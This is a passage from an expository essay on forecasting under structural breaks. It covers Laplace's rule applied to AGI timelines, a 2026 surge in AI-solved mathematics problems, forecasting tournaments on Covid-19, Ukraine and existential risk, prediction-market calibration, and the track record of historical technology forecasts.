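But work has diminishing returns. The 500 extra units may duplicate one another, or be done by people who know less than the pioneers. Davidson allows for this by counting each 1 percent increase in total work as a trial. If the field started from a single unit, growth to 1,000 units took 694 trials, and growth to 1,500 will take 41 more. Laplace's rule then gives about 1 in 18. A low starting chance also lowers the estimate. If each unit is a trial but the first had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, next year's chance is about 1 in 23.

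Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 4 percent when he measured trials in years, 8 percent in researcher-years, and 15 percent in computing power. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. His framework leaves out evidence of how close AI systems had come to AGI, and he meant the estimate as a starting point to which forecasters should add that evidence. The framework also assumes a constant chance of success per trial, although he argues that this affects the results less than the choice of inputs does.

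### The break in mathematics in 2026

A well-measured base rate stopped holding in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians resolved 54 problems from the top 100, about one a year. The most they resolved in a single year was four, in 1984 and 2008. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems and the people working with them resolved 32, more than the total from 1992 to 2025.

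In April 2026 this would have looked like an excellent reference class, with half a century of data and a chance of a given problem being solved that stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 percent a year in every band of the top 300. Computers and the internet had changed how mathematicians worked without raising the rate. Binder's figures imply a slight slowdown, from more than 1.3 resolutions a year before 1992 to about 0.9 afterwards. A trend forecast would therefore have been no better than the old average, and the formula for drift would have supported keeping a long history.

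The break was easy to recognise once it started. If problems were solved independently at the old rate, three in the same month would happen about once in 800 years, and the new pace averaged more than five a month. Breaks like this are easier to detect when events are rare, because a few close together are already very unlikely under the old rate. Ordinary year-to-year variation would have hidden a much smaller break for years.

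Counting has to be consistent. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. Someone watching the list could have mistaken better record-keeping for faster progress in mathematics. Binder's ranking of much-discussed problems is less prone to this error because few people would overlook a solution to one of them.

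Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know how many of the top 100 will fall in the next six months. The table gives five answers.

| Method | Forecast | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate, 1975 to 2025 | 0.5 | AI systems stop solving problems |
| All the data pooled | 0.8 | The past six months count for no more than any other six |
| Newest count, repeated | 32 | New problems of equal difficulty replace the solved ones |
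| Newest rate per problem, applied to the 68 left | 22 | The survivors are no harder than the solved ones |
| Same, if only 40 of the 100 were ever within reach | 6 | AI systems do not improve |

The old rate is now useless, and the pooled rate is hardly better, because the last six months make up about one hundredth of the record and so get about one hundredth of the weight. The forecaster should follow Pesaran and Timmermann's advice for very large breaks and drop the old data.

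The weighting formula also fails if the forecaster measures *B* only from years without a break. For counts of rare, independent events, the variance roughly equals the average, so the historical half-year figures give *B* as about 0.5. Treating the latest count of 32 as the case estimate gives *C* as about 32. The weight on the new count is then 1.6 percent, and the forecast comes to one problem.

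A better approach in such a case is to compare the hypothesis that the old rate still holds with the hypothesis that it has broken. If the old rate still held, the chance of 32 resolutions in six months would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Even a forecaster who had put the odds of a break at one in a billion should have given up the old rate. Averaging suits a rate that may have drifted a little, but it is a poor choice when the evidence shows that the process has changed.

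The newest rate also misleads because it comes from a single half-year and from a stock of problems that shrinks as people solve them. At 32 every six months, the remaining 68 would run out in just over a year. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a warning that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". Mathematicians pose new problems all the time, but a problem needs years of attention to become one of the most discussed.

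The problems still unsolved may also be harder than those already solved. The count of 32 fits equally well if every problem had about a one-in-three chance of being solved or if only 40 were within reach and AI systems solved four-fifths of them. The next six months would bring 22 resolutions in the first case and 6 in the second. Binder offers some evidence for the first. AI systems solved problems at broadly similar rates across the top 300, and counterexamples made up a fifth of their results, compared with a quarter for people over the past decade, so they haven't obviously been solving just one easy type. But how often papers mention a problem is a poor measure of its difficulty, and the systems are still improving, which could push the next count above either figure.

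Other counts from the same months give quite different rates. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses results that OpenAI released in October. The company's model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9 percent. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to 6 percent. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent on another set. In the October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking by AI models, 243 of the 500 entries were open problems with some special cases solved. A forecaster has to choose a list and a definition of "solved" before the newest rate is meaningful, so the reference class problem applies to a few months of data as well as to fifty years of it.

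Counting effort instead of months might help, as it did with Laplace's rule. Binder estimates that nine solutions with usable data cost an average of about $110 each in computing. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, cost about $2.7 million. If many of the remaining problems are more like Navier–Stokes, the number solved in 2027 will depend heavily on how much AI companies choose to spend on them, which neither the old rate nor the newest one takes into account.

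## Forecasting tournaments on events without precedent

Anyone keeping count could see the break in mathematics within weeks of its start. Predicting a break is harder, and forecasting tournaments are the best record of whether people can do it. Contestants give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them after the outcomes are known.

### Why most questions favour no change

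Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in tournaments run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. The project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on about 500 events. The superforecasters came from the most accurate 1 to 2 percent of forecasters, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later paid for Covid-19 forecasts from them.

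The forecasting team's best method of combining many forecasts beat professional intelligence analysts, and part of its advantage came from the way it combined them. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30 percent.

IARPA needed answers it could score within months, so most questions had short deadlines, and most things don't change over a short period. A government with a 20 percent chance of falling within a year has only about a 5 percent chance of falling within three months.

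Tournaments have asked such questions about Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. If a tournament had asked every year from the 2011 uprising onwards whether he would lose power by the end of December, the no-change forecast would have been right 13 times and wrong once, in 2024. As with other rare events, a forecaster who knew the true rate would have scored barely better, and neither forecast would have given any warning of his fall in 2024.

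### Covid-19 cases

Early 2020 was a harder test. On 28 January, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open launched the question *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). Forecasters had to predict the World Health Organization's count on 20 March. The latest count at launch was 2,798, and the highest answer option was "more than 200,000".

Superforecasters answering the same question gave the highest option, "more than 200,000", a 3 percent chance on 20 February, according to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* reports that two weeks later they had seen no reason to change that forecast. By 13 March they had raised it to 13 percent and put 86 percent on a count between 100,000 and 200,000, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The question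 resolved as "more than 200,000" a week later.

The 3 percent is easier to defend than the 13 percent. On 20 February the world had about 76,000 reported cases, and all but about 1,000 were in China, where the outbreak was slowing. To pass 200,000, the count outside China had to double about every four days for four weeks. It did, but a forecaster looking at the world total saw it levelling off, because the slowdown in China hid the growth of many small outbreaks elsewhere.

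By 12 March the count was 125,288, after rising by about 5,000 one day and 7,000 the next. Eurasia Group calculated that at this pace, with the same number of cases added each day, the total would be around 190,000 on 20 March. If cases instead kept growing by about 5.9 percent a day, the total would be 125,288 × 1.059⁸, or roughly 198,000, and the growth rate was itself rising. A plain trend forecast therefore put the outcome almost exactly on the boundary, where a probability near 50 percent would have been reasonable.

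Specialists also guessed low. In a survey that March, the average forecast from 18 American experts was 20,000 US cases by a date when the count was 122,653. Only three of them had the true figure inside the range they thought 80 percent likely. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* first argued that about 14 should have, then withdrew the argument after a reader objected. If 18 people each give the range 10 to 90 for one roll of a hundred-sided die, the result falls inside everyone's range or nobody's, so many misses on one event provide little more evidence than a single miss. Volunteers on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and keeps track records, did about as badly on US cases, partly because testing in New York expanded quickly.

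A larger survey had the same weakness. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 for four figures on the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate than the public, even compared with its most numerate quarter, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic.

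Extending the trend was not a safe rule for epidemics either. In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said there could be a million Ebola cases by the end of that year, but there were about 30,000. Slate Star Codex notes that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci sounded the alarm both times, and credits her with taking a possible disaster seriously, not with knowing which outbreak would grow. It argues more broadly that a 10 percent chance of a devastating pandemic was reason enough to prepare. That is right about the decision, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 3 percent.

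### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Forecasters did much better two years later. The table shows each forecast scored as a yes-or-no answer. The Metaculus figures come from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict*, and the figure for Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*.

| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
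| Over 200,000 Covid-19 cases by 20 March 2020 | 20 February 2020 | Superforecasters | 3% | 0.94 |
| Same | 13 March 2020 | Superforecasters | 13% | 0.76 |
| Russia invades Ukraine | 12 December 2021 | Metaculus | 35% | 0.42 |
| Same | 18 January 2022 | Metaculus | 52% | 0.23 |
| Same | 12 February 2022 | Metaculus | 65% | 0.12 |
| Same | 14 February 2022 | Manifold | 36% | 0.41 |
| Same | 19 February 2022 | Metaculus | 75% | 0.06 |

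Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. Metaculus users had thought an invasion more likely than not for five weeks, while many commentators still doubted it. Forecasters on a site run by the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a final probability of 89 percent that more than 50,000 Russian troops would enter Ukraine outside Crimea.

This success depended on visible evidence and on precedent. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 and had backed a war in the Donbas ever since, and satellite photographs showed its troops gathering at the border. Forecasters did worse at predicting the advance into Kyiv, which had no recent precedent. As late as 11 February, Metaculus users gave only an 8 percent chance that Russian troops would be in Kyiv during 2022.

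Forecasters with the best records were not always the most accurate. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* reports that shortly before the invasion, the median Metaculus user gave it a 79 percent chance, while the site's own forecast, which gave more weight to people with strong records, gave it 65 percent. This kind of caution improves scores on most questions. Here it put the site's forecast 14 percentage points further from the outcome, though a single event can't show that the weighting was a mistake.

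### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had asked experts for much longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a study in which they struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers after 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen experts in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes.

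India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Over the two rounds, 5 of 42 questions had the answer "yes" within 25 years, a base rate of 12 percent. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists clearly beat both the no-change forecast and the base rate. That is impressive because the base rate was calculated from the actual outcomes, which nobody could have known in 1988. On borders, where 9 of 40 questions had the answer "yes", specialists did no better than the others, although both groups beat the base rate.

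One specialist's explanation from 1997 is an example of a good departure from the base rate. The specialist wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them. Sanctions would not hold back nationalism in South Asia or North Korea, however, so the specialist judged that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested a bomb nine years later.

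This is good evidence that causal knowledge can improve on a base rate. But to give forecasters a chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics in which between 5 and 25 percent of cases change over 25 years, and they describe the period as placid. The specialists were distinguishing among countries within a stable process, because neither the physics of the bomb nor most of the reasons for wanting one had changed since the 1940s.

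### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that touched on rapidly changing technology. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate and pandemics. They worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved others' accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

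By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the largest surprises. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened for AI, and the median forecast for the two climate technologies.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | Far above most forecasts | 9.3% | 21.4% |
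| AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | Far above most forecasts | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | Above most forecasts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

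Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. The misses are related, because faster progress in AI raises all the scores together. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four. If the olympiad result never occurred without the other three, the chance would be as high as 2.3 percent, their figure for the olympiad. The superforecasters still missed badly, but their forecasts were closer to one large error about AI than to four errors.

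Both groups expected too little from AI and too much from climate technology, so the tournament shows no general bias for or against change. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in every row of the table, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The topics differed in how progress happens. An AI company can raise a test score as soon as it has trained a better model, and in 2022 spending on training was growing quickly. Cheap green hydrogen needs new plants, cheap electricity and customers willing to sign contracts, all of which take years. Forecasters may also have used the falling cost of solar panels as a reference class for hydrogen, which had no record of falling costs. The no-change forecast would have been nearly perfect for carbon capture, since plants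 were already capturing about 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, but it would have failed badly for AI.

A forecaster therefore needed to know which kind of topic each question was about, and few people did. Individual participants did not beat the no-change forecast or the trend forecast, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, much as in IARPA's tournaments. The participants still did far better than members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating the no-change forecast but not the trend forecast.

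The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term warnings to believe. They found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. More questions will close in 2030, providing another test of the disagreement. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

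Good forecasters have kept underestimating AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly and reports that it solved one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026, though that summer top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening by the end of the year at only 5 percent.

### A million resolved contracts

Tournaments have at most hundreds of questions, while prediction markets have hundreds of thousands because anyone can trade their contracts. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents can be read as a 62 percent chance. *The knowability of the future* (2026) covers about one million resolved contracts from four platforms, in twelve subject areas, over periods from hours to years. Its main finding is that prices are well calibrated, even early on, when information is scarce. It also found systematic biases,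 but they did not overturn that result.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured such biases by subject, using 353 million trades on two platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket. The method fits one formula to each subject and time horizon:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the price is an accurate probability. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 percent. For political contracts on Kalshi a week before the outcome, *b* was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83 percent. By the same formula, an event priced at 10 cents would happen about 2 percent of the time.

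Traders in political markets priced unlikely events too high. Weather prices in the last two days had the opposite problem of being too extreme. Sports prices were nearly accurate close to the event but too near 50 percent more than a month ahead. Le estimates that about half of the raw variation in *b* is noise, but the political bias appeared on both platforms.

These findings provide little evidence about sudden technological change. Le's six subjects are sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment, so the analysis has no separate result for technology. It also leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95, where a market would price a very unlikely event. Most of the million contracts concern matches, elections and prices, so these dominate the average.

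Scoring is even harder for events with no fixed date, which include most inventions. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 inventions a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years. After five years, about ten have arrived and the other 90 questions are still open. Scoring only the settled questions would make the forecasts look far too low, because all ten of those inventions arrived after being given a 20 percent chance.

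Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every true probability. The forecasts still looked too low at every check before the last deadline, and correct after it. On Metaculus, 35 of 2,018 settled questions had deadlines later than the day Lehmann collected the data, such as one on whether the Taliban would take the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 raised the observed frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. The remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, or to ask for a separate probability for each year.

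The olympiad question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked what year AI would win, so it had an answer in 2025 only because AI systems won so soon. Judging forecasters mainly on questions like this while slower milestones remain open would give a biased picture of their accuracy. But that bias can't explain the misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, because those questions asked for scores by fixed dates.

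### The dispute over extreme events

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb objects to judging forecasters by yes-or-no questions because the score ignores how much each event matters. Suppose 99 epidemics kill 1,000 people each and one kills 10 million. Someone who answers "no" every time to "Will this epidemic kill more than a million?" gets a Brier score of 0.01, close to perfect, but is wrong about the epidemic that caused 99 percent of the deaths. The Covid-19 question would have had the same answer whether the count had been 201,000 or 2 million.

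Tetlock and colleagues count Taleb among the "radical skeptics", who hold that forecasting the distant future is futile because tiny events can change the course of history. Tetlock's group call themselves "meliorists" and claim only that some topics are predictable for some time. Their best argument is that giving no weight to past accuracy assumes a break so complete that nothing learned before it still applies, which is itself a very confident forecast.

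But their data also partly support Taleb. In 1997 they asked forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave 5 percent within ten years and 11 percent within 25, while the others gave 13 and 18. Nobody used one, and the specialists' average Brier score was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, reversing the ranking.

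Nobody can tell from a single history which group had the better estimate. Even if the true risk had been 5 percent a year, there would have been a 28 percent chance of going 25 years without a nuclear war.

For dangers of this kind, Tetlock and colleagues propose the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 percent gets 0.84, a modest gap. The logarithmic scores are 3.8 and 2.5. This gives forecasters a reason to take small chances seriously and to distinguish 1 percent from 1 in 1,000. It doesn't answer Taleb's complaint about size, since it also treats a small disaster and a huge one alike.

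They also want the two camps to design studies together and to state beforehand what result would change their minds. A sceptic might predict, for example, that experts will have no advantage beyond five years. Such studies would help settle how far ahead forecasting skill extends on ordinary topics. Breaks are harder to study because good calibration on ordinary questions can hide bad forecasts of breaks.

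Suppose a forecaster assigns a 5 percent probability to each of 1,000 events. For 980 routine events the true chance is 5 percent, and 49 happen. For the other 20, which are unprecedented, the true chance is 50 percent, and 10 happen. Overall, 5.9 percent of the events happen. Chance alone often moves such a figure by 0.7 points, so the forecaster looks well calibrated, even though the forecasts for the unprecedented events were ten times too low.

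Scoring the breaks separately would reveal errors that large, but not smaller ones. Showing that events forecast at 2 percent happen 4 percent of the time takes at least 200 independent questions. Questions about breaks are rarely independent, because a single break, such as the recent acceleration in AI, can settle dozens of them at once.

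## A century of forecasts about new technologies

Sudden breaks are rare, so a few years of tournaments can't include many, but written forecasts about technology go back more than a century. Researchers have collected old forecasts and checked which came true, which is close to what Hanson asked for in 2005 when he proposed treating past predictions as a reference class. Typically, a little under half of the forecasts came true, but the share ranges from 3 to 95 percent, depending on who made them, what they were about and how strict the marking was.

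### Different ways of marking

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers predictions that Americans made over those fifty years. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) covers 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) uses forecasts that gave a specific year for the predicted event.

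*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from 1990s publications, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* describes a study of Japan's Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and then answer again.

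| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions, 1890 to 1940 | It had come true or was coming true | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges, on average, rated it a good prediction of something that had happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Events forecast for a named year | The event missed that year by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time span | 38 to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
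| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| HSE University | 167 transport topics since the 1970s | The development had happened | 25% |

The gap between 14 and 76 percent accuracy for long-range forecasts comes partly from how the two studies scored them. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a guided mortar round for 2010, and a working one appeared in 2003. Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as wrong because they allowed an error of at most 4.5 years in either direction. Kott and Perconti would count it as right because the round existed by 2010. They also required only that a system work, not that any army had bought it in quantity.

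Kott and Perconti's success rate rises to 81 percent if every forecast that was at least half right counts, and to 89 percent if every forecast that pointed to a still-promising line of research counts. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. That standard makes sense for a manager choosing what research to fund, but a 1950s prediction that fusion power was 20 years away would also meet it, despite being wrong about the date.

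A fairer test includes forecasts that something will not happen. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 forecast that nine developments in mental health care would occur and nine others would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20.

Wise compared predictions of change with predictions that things would stay the same, over a period that included the spread of cars, aeroplanes and radio. Neither kind was significantly more accurate than the other. One reason may be that people seldom publish a prediction of no change unless others expect change, so Wise's sample probably leaves out many of the easy ones.

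### How sure the forecasters were

Few old forecasts included probabilities, so their calibration is hard to test. Kahn and Wiener came close, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, interprets this as their probability that the innovations would arrive. He supports this reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or a 17 to 83 percent chance. They presumably rated the main 100 higher.

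If two of the most respected futurists of their day had given each of their hundred forecasts a 92.5 percent chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.47. Answering "no" to all of them would have scored 0.45, and giving each a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25. On this reading, the futurists did slightly worse than if they had answered "no" every time.

Muehlhauser also cautions that Kahn and Wiener called their book a framework for speculation and denied that they were predicting any particular aspect of the future. He adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so we can't tell how hard they were to predict.

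### Futurists and their markers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had not become famous by predicting well. The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of their nonfiction and scored its predictions about technology and its effects. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

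| Writer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous ones | Share correct, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The markers also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. On the hardest predictions, which went beyond the trend or had no trend to go on, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, both at least as good as their overall records. Heinlein got 1 of 17. Some forecasters therefore had some success with bold predictions, although the markers rated the difficulty decades later, already knowing the outcomes.

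Other people would have marked some of these predictions differently. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. A reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that the markers had called this prediction wrong. Leech, who worked on the Arb report, often laughed at a claim before realising that it had come true under a different name.

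Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model mark one of Asimov's articles using Arb's rules. Its marks matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that appeared in both sets, and were generally harsher. Disagreement on 3 predictions in 10 is large compared with the differences between the writers.

The software engineer Dan Luu got much lower figures for the professional futurists on a Wikipedia list. Of those whose predictions were precise enough to score, Patrick Dixon got 10 percent right, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

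Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on how his predictions are marked. Admirers quote 86 percent, but Luu got 7 percent from the Wikipedia list that one of them had cited. A 2013 project that marked his 1999 predictions about 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. According to Hines, a futurist who collects such figures, Kurzweil claimed that 78 percent of his predictions were exactly right, and Hines and his colleagues scored their own forecasts at about 67 percent. Forecasters who mark themselves tend to score higher than Kahn and Wiener did with Albright's independent judges.

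The choice of forecasters also affects the result. People become well-known futurists by making bold predictions, so a list of them leaves out cautious forecasters. Luu found no accurate forecasters on the list and added some from memory, such as the engineer Steve Yegge, whose predictions from 2004 were about 50 percent right. Luu admits that picking people this way could bias the comparison. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* warns that unless researchers choose old predictions systematically, they may study only those that were right or spectacularly wrong.

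### Were fast-moving fields harder?

Several of the studies suggest the opposite. Albright's judges marked about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, but fewer than half in all other fields. The forecasts they rated highest included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and those they rated lowest were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

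Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with forecasts about gathering, processing and disrupting information 87 percent accurate and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 65 percent accurate. HSE University reports that only a quarter of the Japanese forecasts about transport, where infrastructure lasts for decades, came true.

Albright's explanation is that trends towards better and cheaper computing were already visible in 1967. This supports using rates of change as the reference class.

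But these are mostly lists of things that forecasters expected to arrive, and such a list will score better in a field where more of the things people imagine arrive. Suppose engineers can imagine 100 devices in each of two fields, and 80 eventually work in one field but only 30 in the other. Someone who picks ten at random from each can expect to get eight right in the first and three in the second.

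To rule this out, researchers would also have to count the technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti did not, though they consider such misses as serious as false alarms. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that the futurists of the 1960s expected too much in most fields and too little in electronics. So they underestimated the total change even in the field where their hit rate was best, because the technologies they forecast arrived along with many they had not thought of.

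The military comparison has other weaknesses. Many of the 38 information forecasts depended on the same improvement in computer chips, so they provide less evidence than 38 independent successes would. One physical forecast was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that laser weapons would not be available, so at least one had to be wrong. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way.

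Not every study found a difference between fields. The research behind Fye and colleagues' work sorted 310 forecasts by nine attributes, including the area of technology and how mature it was, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Fye and colleagues found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

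### Which methods did best

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, such as asking experts. But forecasters can only extend a trend that somebody has measured, and people mostly measure established technologies. Some of the advantage may therefore come from using quantitative methods on easier questions.

In Wise's sample, general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to forecasting accuracy, and specialist knowledge was unrelated to it. Luu, by contrast, concluded that the accurate forecasters were those who understood their subject in depth, but he had picked those forecasters because he remembered them as accurate.

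Asking experts twice doesn't seem to help either. In the Japanese transport surveys, accuracy was 26.4 percent in the first round and 23.4 percent in the second. If the study's 647 observations split evenly between the rounds, chance could easily produce a gap that small, but the second round shows no sign of the intended improvement. *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) examined five national surveys and found that in most cases the experts' answers were more spread out in the second round than in the first.

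HSE University also reports that forecasts were least accurate for technologies that had just entered use or were going through their first improvements, and much more accurate for early research and for technologies already spreading. At that middle stage, experts have to guess which of several workable designs will sell, as with battery and hydrogen cars. A maturing technology can therefore become harder to forecast for a time, even as its record grows.

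In a 1978 book, the political scientist William Ascher compared decades of American forecasts on subjects such as population, energy, transport and technology. He thought the choice of method mattered less than the forecaster's core assumptions, because a sophisticated method could not make up for wrong ones. Many assumptions were wrong because they were out of date, a problem he called "assumption drag". Population forecasters in the 1940s, for example, went on assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had begun. An outdated base rate causes the same problem, even when the forecaster has the latest data and a good model, because one number inside the model comes from an earlier period.

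Most of the futurists Luu studied made a mistake typical of extending trends. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year each year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year each year. Luu puts the actual annual gains at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil started from a rate that was too high and assumed it would speed up.

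In 1998, Dixon correctly forecast that phone lines would become cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Mobile phones and the internet made extra lines unnecessary. His mistake fits Wise's finding that people predict a technology's effects less accurately than the technology itself. The tests of cost curves support extending a trend in a measured quantity such as price, but they don't show that anyone can predict what people will do with the cheaper product.

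### Forecasting from similar products

Companies launching a new product have no sales record to extend, so they often borrow one from an earlier product. The usual tool is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people buy on their own initiative and others because they see people who already have the product:

share of the market that buys this year = (*p* + *q* × share that already has it) × share that does not have it yet

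Here *p* measures independent buying and *q* measures imitation. Before the launch, the company takes both values from an earlier product and guesses the size of the whole market.

Suppose a company could compare its new gadget with either of two earlier ones. Product A had a *p* of 0.03 and a *q* of 0.38, and product B had a *p* of 0.01 and a *q* of 0.5.

| Years after launch | Share of the market reached, using A | Share of the market reached, using B |
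|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 27% | 12% |
| 10 | 78% | 63% |

After five years, one forecast is more than twice the other, and the company has to choose between them when planning its first factory. A wrong guess about the size of the market would add further error. Paul Goodwin and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind on consumer electronics in 2013 and found that the errors were often large.

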